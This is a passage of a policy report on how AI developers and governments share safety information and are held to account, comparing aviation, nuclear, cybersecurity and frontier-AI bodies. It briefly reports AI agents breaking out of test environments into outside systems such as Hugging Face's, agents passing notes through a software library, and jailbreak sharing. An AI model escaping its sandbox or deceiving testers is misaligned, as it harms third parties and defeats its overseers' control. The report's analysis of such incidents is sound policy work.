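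American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO shares lessons from events at its members' plants. About every two years, it also sends a team, including staff from rival operators, to each plant to watch people work for around two weeks and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it presents them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others.

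The others have good reason to care, because a serious accident at one plant could close down the whole industry, as the political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). American law also requires each operator to contribute to the damages from an accident at anyone else's plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

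Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The government had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the fall can't be credited to INPO alone. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's letter to the company's directors, which helped to push out its top executives, came only after the shutdown.

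Peer review can also miss a physical danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had prevented the damage.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the model to other countries in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Its members run nearly all the world's commercial reactors, and they managed to agree on mutual inspections before the Cold War ended. But no worldwide insurer or regulator backs WANO. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when its Fukushima plant failed in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on daily operation. After the accident, the association added emergency preparedness and aspects of plant design, and it scheduled reviews every four years instead of every six.

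### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has two main kinds of information-sharing body. Emergency response teams help organisations handle attacks and coordinate the repair of software flaws. The first, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from 1988, and a global association now links hundreds of such teams. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) each serve one industry, such as banking or health care. The US government began encouraging industries to set them up in 1998.

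Both depend on members contributing, but each member does better by leaving that to the others. Suppose that ten companies belong to a centre, that each loses the equivalent of 3 units in staff time and legal risk by reporting an attack, and that each report is worth 1 unit to every other member. If all ten report, each gains 9 − 3 = 6 units. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains the full 9. If every company stays silent for this reason, none gains anything. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), and added that companies may cut their own security spending when they expect to learn from others.

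In mid-2018, roughly 190 non-federal organisations were connected to the US government's automated system for exchanging signs of cyberattack, such as the internet addresses hackers use, but only six were contributing. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of entries had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one big contributor had stopped. Users have also found many entries of little value, because an address without context doesn't tell a hospital whether it is in danger. NASA's aviation safety analysts can avoid much of this lack of context by asking a pilot what happened.

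Companies also fear that what they share will be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reassure them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the main protections in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025): companies keep legal privilege over what they share, the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use it for enforcement.

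Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it about six weeks later. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives worried during the gap that the government was hearing less about attacks. Alger (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said some organisations had paused sharing altogether. Neither account gives the number of lost reports, but the reaction is what one would expect if legal protection matters. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

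### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

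- flaws in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and tampering with training data
- threats to models, including who is trying to gain unauthorised access and how
- "capabilities of concern", including a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The agreement lets recipients use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it allows nine uses, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Without this restriction, a company might hesitate to describe a dangerous capability, since the description could help a rival build it.

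In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. They had also worked on datasets for testing how models handle prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The update doesn't give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute, how fast warnings travel or whether anyone has used a rival's information to build a better product. The Forum could publish yearly totals and old, anonymised cases without helping an attacker.

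The best-known use of the Forum is to detect attempts to copy models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as training one model on outputs prompted from another. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to distill its models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

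The Forum's director gave Congress a safety argument for this, saying that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The companies also have a commercial interest, because copying lets a competitor catch up cheaply. The free-rider problem is weak here, since each company wants the others to block the same accounts. The case is therefore evidence that the channel works when members face a common rival, but it is harder for members to tell each other about their own failures.

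### The incidents of summer 2026

There is no public evidence that members used the Forum to share information about the break-ins of summer 2026, though they may have done so privately. Hugging Face is not a member, and it reported the July breach to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently learned that its agents had hacked another company only from Hugging Face's public announcement.

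The Forum might have been more useful in late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had not yet recognised it as an incident and so had no warning to share. The behaviour seems to fit "capabilities of concern", and the Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels rather than in formal reports to authorities. A warning in early June would have given Anthropic and Google, both members, a reason to check how well their test environments were sealed. Both later disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems during hacking tests.

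Security professionals organised more visibly. At a UN event later in July, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, said it would hold a closed meeting that week for companies' security chiefs to compare what they knew about the breach. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, about 200 security chiefs had spent a weekend working on joint advice, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*. They could move quickly because the association already existed and its members knew one another.

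### What competitors may discuss

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from antitrust law. But the exemption covers only cybersecurity and does not allow companies to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

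The legal risk of a safety discussion therefore depends on its subject. If OpenAI told its rivals that agents could escape through a flaw in widely used software, the 2015 exemption would probably apply while the law remained in force. A warning that a new model could help a novice grow a pathogen is not about cybersecurity, so the companies would have to rely on the general argument that the warning does not harm competition, which looks strong. If OpenAI proposed that all six companies hold back their next models until they had better safeguards, it would be discussing future competition, and customers could complain that the companies had agreed to withhold a product.

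The Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Sending certain technical details to a foreign company can count as an export, so export controls would make it harder to admit Chinese developers, even if the members wanted to.

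Antitrust law probably limits agreements about conduct more than it limits exchanges of warnings. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The lack of oversight would make the body quicker to set up, but could leave it more vulnerable to antitrust claims. American judges have protected stock exchanges' rules from such claims largely because a government commission supervises them.

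### Government-backed and international bodies

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, responded in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the established centres could do the job. In February 2026 a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI centre does not appear to have opened.

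The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws. *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, by Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Paul Hastings, describes it as a direct response to new models that can find flaws quickly. Companies and researchers send reports to a system run by the institute that houses CERT/CC, where software helps remove duplicates and identify the most urgent reports.

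Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts and feared that reports could wait for weeks or months. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, pointed out that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. She also questioned why the Treasury should lead the project, because researchers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and the cybersecurity agency. Still, she thought that checking reports and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if done well. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI finds, so a developer whose model had deceived its testers would have little reason to report it there.

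Other parts of the American system are still changing. A new council for talks between government and industry lacks its predecessor's liability protections, a gap criticised in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. On 12 November, the president's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, described possible approaches but no decision. The cybersecurity agency, which has the closest ties to such companies, has been absent from public discussion of the task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

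Outside the United States, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French nonprofit, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) on 8 July. It is meant to combine evidence from cybersecurity companies, AI experts and public institutions into a regularly updated account of how attackers use AI. The network also looks for ways to fund independent evaluation in countries that have little of it. Contributors include Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense and CeSIA, and the organisers promised first results for 10 and 11 November. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* also describes a more ambitious aim, an international coalition that could respond quickly to AI threats.

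INTAiC grew out of work such as *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), which argued that without openness about AI breaches and misuse, governments lack the evidence to respond. The network could help countries that belong to none of the American arrangements. For now it is closer to a research project than to ASRS, because it pools evidence for policymakers and has not announced a protected channel for developers to report their own failures.

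### Which features the AI bodies have

The table compares the AI arrangements with the older ones on five features that helped those to work.

| Body | Neutral host | Protection for reporters | Broad membership | Feedback | Link to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Yes, NASA | Yes, limited immunity | Yes, anyone in US aviation | Yes, alerts and a public database | Yes, the FAA funds it and receives alerts |
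| INPO | Partly, the operators own it | Yes, confidential reviews | Yes, all US operators | Yes, reviews and lessons | Yes, the regulator can read reviews |
| US cybersecurity centres | Mostly, nonprofits run by members | Yes, until the 2015 law expires | Varies by industry | Yes, of uneven quality | Partly, they work with agencies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly, the companies support it | Partly, by agreement | No, six companies | Yes, by its own account | Not yet, it is exploring one |
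| Gold Eagle | Disputed, the Treasury leads it | Partly, under existing law | Voluntary | Planned | Yes, several agencies |
| INTAiC | Mostly, a nonprofit that Microsoft helps fund | None announced | Open to many sectors, few AI developers | Planned, as analysis | No |

The Forum's small membership lets engineers at six companies with similar problems speak candidly and notice if one company never contributes. But it leaves out Chinese developers, Mistral AI and xAI, as well as companies such as Hugging Face that suffer the consequences. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, voluntarily at first, but in June Meserole still listed the same six members.

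Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small group. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by removing a name and a flight number. If the Forum circulated an anonymous report about a test in which hundreds of agents passed notes through a software library, the recipients could probably guess which company it came from. AI developers therefore need stronger legal protection than airline pilots do, or a delay before details circulate.

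### Confidentiality and accountability

A confidential body can shield its members from the people they should answer to. Six companies might know that a common safeguard fails while hospitals and regulators continue to rely on it. Executives might also come to think that telling the Forum is enough.

Aviation separates confidential reporting from investigation and enforcement. The law protects a pilot's report to NASA, but the FAA can still investigate the same mistake using radar records or another witness. An airline must still notify the authorities of an accident, and a court can still award damages. Under a similar arrangement for AI, regulators would be unable to use OpenAI's message to the Forum as evidence against it, but OpenAI would still have to report the event wherever the law required and hand over its logs if the regulator demanded them.

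The Forum's May 2026 paper recommended that sharing arrangements should not "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations", since companies would otherwise share less. This could mean that the act of sending a message should not in itself create a new duty, which is reasonable, or that companies should not have to report what they learn through the Forum. Several reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. If Google warned OpenAI through the Forum that OpenAI's agents were inside a hospital's network, OpenAI would then be aware of the incident. Exempting what a company learns this way would allow it to know of a serious incident and tell no authority.

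Nuclear power has a closer link between the two channels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read INPO's reviews, but the public cannot. A campaign group sued for access to INPO reports that the commission held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. This arrangement lets at least one public authority check whether peer review is working. A similar right to inspect the Forum's exchanges would answer much of the criticism that outsiders cannot check them, though members might respond by sharing less. An AI company also gives up little by leaving the Forum, whereas an American nuclear operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

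The Forum also differs from ASRS in that its agreement is between companies, so an engineer who sees agents on the open internet depends on managers to pass on the warning. NASA takes ASRS reports from individuals, who can describe their own mistakes and their employer's failings without asking permission. California accepts incident reports from the public, but it can also take the engineer's employer to court. An AI version of ASRS would need a host that cannot punish anyone. One candidate is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models but does not regulate their developers, if Congress gave it the power to promise confidentiality.

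## Cooperation among governments on frontier AI

Governments need their own ways to share information about frontier AI, because the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another without telling any health ministry. Governments can cooperate by agreeing on what the evidence shows, testing models in the same way, giving one another access to models and keeping a channel open for emergencies. By December 2026 they had started on all four, with the most progress on evidence and testing.

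### Two scientific panels

Governments that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on rules. Two groups of scientists now summarise the evidence on AI for governments. One group, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up by resolution in August 2025. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN member states.

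| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise the science on general-purpose AI and its risks, without recommending policies | Summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, without prescribing policies |
| Members | About 100 experts write it under Bengio; around 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts | 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed from more than 2,600 candidates on the Secretary-General's recommendation; at most two from any country |
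| Output | An interim report (May 2024), full reports (January 2025 and February 2026) and two short updates (autumn 2025) | One summary report a year, the first due at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 |
| Independence | The writers control the text; the British government provides the secretariat | Members serve in a personal capacity and declare conflicts of interest; UN staff cannot be members |
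| American position | Nominated an adviser for the first full report but did not back the second | Voted against the appointments |

The International AI Safety Report has a longer record than the UN panel and concentrates on the dangers that matter most for frontier models, but it depends on a single government for staff and money. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak to every country, since the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. But the United States is home to most leading developers, and it called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two American academics serve on it.

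Both groups move more slowly than the technology. Bengio's team had already added the two updates because a year was too long between reports, and the second full report came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither group can compel a company to hand over data. If Anthropic will not show a parliamentary committee the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, a UN panel has no better means of getting it.

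### The same test, different answers

Scientific panels depend on tests that others run, and a test result from one country is useful in another only if both would have measured the same thing. Making tests comparable is the main work of the network of government AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

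In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it invented facts when answering questions about a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the way an institute had optimised the model to run on its computers. For instance, storing the parameters at lower numerical precision makes a model cheaper to run but alters some of its answers. Two governments can therefore get different scores for what they believe is the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

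Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025, which the participants describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts meant to make the models breach privacy, assist with violent or non-violent crime, infringe intellectual property or ignore their safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people also reviewed them. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language.

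An unreliable AI judge can lead officials to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous prompts in both English and Telugu. If the judge recognises every harmful answer in English but misses half of them in Telugu, the reported failure rates will be 10% in English and 5% in Telugu, and officials will conclude that the model is safer in Telugu. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks of the AI judge.

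In mid-2025 the network turned to AI agents, with one group of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. Because the field was so new, the organisers cared more about how to run the tests than about the scores. They had to examine, among other choices, how many attempts to allow. If an agent succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of independent attempts, a country that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, and a country that allows ten will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If both countries' laws required extra safeguards above 50%, the agent would need them only in the second.

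These exercises are more useful than their modest subject suggests, because the common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call would be unworkable without them. They are weaker as evidence that governments will share sensitive findings, because the first two used models anyone could download, and the published list of participants in the second did not include the United States.

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States, its two most prominent members, had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of issues such as bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June,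 when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The network's new name describes work that an American administration hostile to regulation can still support. It also commits members to less, because governments can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing to act on it.

### Who gets to use the models

The network's members could all download Llama, but the most capable American models run on their developers' computers, and the US government can stop foreigners from using them. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, citing national security. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* says the order was only to block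 foreign nationals. Both accounts could be correct if Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality. In either case, the order cut off hospitals and security teams in allied countries along with everyone else. Anthropic has since released newer frontier models to the public.

G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. Heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined them for a working session on access to frontier models and cyberattack threats. Bitter reports that the leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs.

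They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreigners use advanced American models despite the restrictions. iTnews reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. President Macron said he expected progress within weeks. A month later, Bitter could cite only reports of an American-led coalition based on the idea.

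The scheme would be valuable to trusted partners. A French hospital group, for example, could look for flaws in its own software with the same tools an attacker might use. But partners would have permission only to use the model, not to examine it, so the French government would be no better able to judge whether the model was safe. Whoever grants trusted status could also withdraw it, and the order of 12 June showed how quickly that could happen.

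Other G7 members are spending heavily to reduce this dependence, for example through the EU's InvestAI programme. Small countries cannot spend on that scale, and many lack the computing power to run even open-weight models. At the usual precision, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so a government would need at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to load the model. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of such chips to give each country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). A pool would help a Caribbean government test open models but would not give it access to closed ones.

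### Washington and Beijing

China belongs to neither the testing network nor the G7, so to share information, it and the United States rely on a separate channel, which has already lapsed once.

| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official talks on AI, in Geneva | No agreement announced |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
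| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start talks between the governments on AI |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue under Trump, during trade talks in the United States | Further talks |
| 23 to 25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | According to Washington, agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

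According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations at the Geneva talks were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel did not survive the change of US president, mainly because of how it was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

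The new dialogue has more senior leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US side, according to Reuters sources cited in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent has direct access to Trump and meets the Chinese side regularly, so the talks are harder to neglect than those in Geneva. But China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), so a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt discussion of runaway AI agents.

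The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The United States and China instead set out what they had agreed in separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both promise a communication channel for incidents and another round of talks by or in November.

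Two months later, neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

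After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions the round of talks due that month. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is better to treat it as one side's understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

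The best argument for the incident channel is that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, as a Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned. For example, AI agents from an American laboratory might break into a Chinese bank. Beijing would have less reason to retaliate if Washington could, within the hour, identify the agents as American, say that nobody ordered the attack, and explain how to block them.

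The call can be made in time only if the developer has already noticed the break-in and told American officials. OpenAI's slowness over the Hugging Face breach makes that doubtful. The Chinese official who answers must also believe the explanation, and trust is hard to establish in a first call during a crisis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the governments initially discussed alerts only for incidents that threaten national security. With a threshold that high, officials might go years without using the channel. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other before every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including tests, so messages were routine. Regular notices about minor AI incidents would likewise keep the AI channel in use.

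Rivalry affects some of these exchanges more than others. Days before Bessent announced the military understanding, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that competition did not affect the promise to keep humans involved, which is plausible, because neither side gives up an advantage by making it. Testing methods are riskier to share, because a detailed test for dangerous hacking ability can reveal what the country that wrote it already knows how to do.

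### Geneva, New York and Bridgetown

The UN's Global Dialogue is meant for the majority of countries, which take no part in the G7, the testing network or the talks between the United States and China. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside ITU's annual AI summit. Its mandate is to let governments and others compare approaches, and it ends with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a decision. Like the scientific panel, it does not cover military AI.

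Military questions go to the Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September and again on 24 November, in an open debate on technology and conflict. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. He also asked countries to use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

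Guterres had made his most specific request a day earlier in Bridgetown, at a special summit on AI safety hosted by Barbados. He asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, reported that participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, much as the Call for Control had proposed in September. The summit's own Call to Action mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

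The deadline is useful because a later meeting can check whether countries met it. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work would fall to a successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen when he set the deadline. AFP considered international regulation unrealistic while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Trump had told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

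China, unlike the United States, presents itself as a supporter of global rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The proposal aimed to promote joint innovation, help developing countries and better coordinate rules and standards. It did not describe inspections or a duty to report incidents. At the same conference in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. An organisation offering technology and training would appeal to countries that have lost access to American models, whether or not it improved safety. If many countries joined, China would gain influence over technical standards, and the organisation would compete with the UN to convene governments on AI.

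### A few capable states or all of them?

Governments disagree about which of these settings should have priority. The argument for small groups is that few countries host frontier developers, and fewer still have intelligence services that can judge whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon. A small group can share a dangerous finding without giving it to 193 governments, some of which might use it. It can also act quickly, as the Seoul signatories did when they set up the testing network. In December 2026, American officials briefed Britain on the weaknesses in internet cryptography early enough for its cybersecurity agency to assess them independently.

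One argument for universal bodies is that countries AI can harm should have a say in how it is governed. A model built in California can be used against a hospital in Bridgetown, though Barbados had no part in the decision to release it. Guterres told the Security Council that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures. Victims are also often the first to notice an incident, so a system that excludes most of the world's victims will miss warnings. In its 2025 report, the World Internet Conference argued for a UN-centred framework because individual countries struggle to impose effective limits on a technology that crosses borders, yet none can escape its effects.

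Few of the contacts described here are known to have changed what anyone did. The clearest examples are in testing. In 2025 the American and British institutes attacked the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' agreement, and both companies made changes. OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within a business day. Each institute dealt directly with the companies, so this is better evidence for government testing than for cooperation between governments. The cryptography briefing, which let Britain make its own assessment, is a more direct example of such cooperation. The joint exercises changed how institutes run and interpret tests. The meetings at Evian, Geneva, Bridgetown and Shenzhen produced assignments, summaries and promises, and some are too recent to have produced more.

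On that record the small groups are ahead, but the same year exposed their main weakness, which is that they work only as well as their most powerful member wants them to. The United States made the decision with the largest effect on other countries, its order of 12 June, without its partners. Membership also follows alliances more closely than capability. Bitter observes that the G7's framework excludes China, so it leaves out many of the best open-weight models.

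The universal bodies have had little effect so far, partly because they are new and governments have asked them only to talk. Worldwide agreement can be quick when the duty is narrow, as it was with the nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl. The Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina applied similar reasoning to the two AI powers, calling a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommending narrow topics such as evaluation methods, joint exercises, shared terminology and incident communication.

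The two sides of this dispute are partly arguing about different tasks. Tests that involve classified knowledge about weapons belong in a small group, because a leak would do more harm than wider participation would do good. When an AI agent is already attacking computers abroad, warnings should go through a system that includes every country, since any of them could be attacked next and the warning need not contain the dangerous details. No rule requires members of the testing network to tell other countries what they find. Countries outside the group would benefit if members committed to passing on any finding that calls for urgent action, with the sensitive parts removed.

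A universal warning system would also need governments to learn of incidents in their own countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the areas with the most evident gaps. Public information may miss confidential arrangements, and the sample does not represent the world. Still, most governments that joined a warning system tomorrow would have no reliable way to learn of incidents at home, and could pass on only what developers, victims or journalists happened to tell them.

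## Holding AI developers to account

A government that relies on developers to report incidents needs a way to hold them to account when their reports are late, incomplete or false. This requires a standard for the developer's conduct, an explanation from the developer, a judgement by someone else, and a consequence if the judgement goes against the developer. The last three come from Bovens's definition of accountability, and they cannot be applied without a standard. Most arrangements that apply to AI developers lack at least one of the four.

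### Checks on voluntary commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect their parameters from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

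The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, at 92%, though half of them earned those points automatically because they don't make such models. They did worst on protecting model parameters, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

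A zero doesn't prove that a company's security is weak, because the companies had promised to publish information about only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of security could help a thief. A high score doesn't prove that a promise changed anything, either. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which were often vague and didn't assign anyone to check them. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such promises on what they had done about each one.

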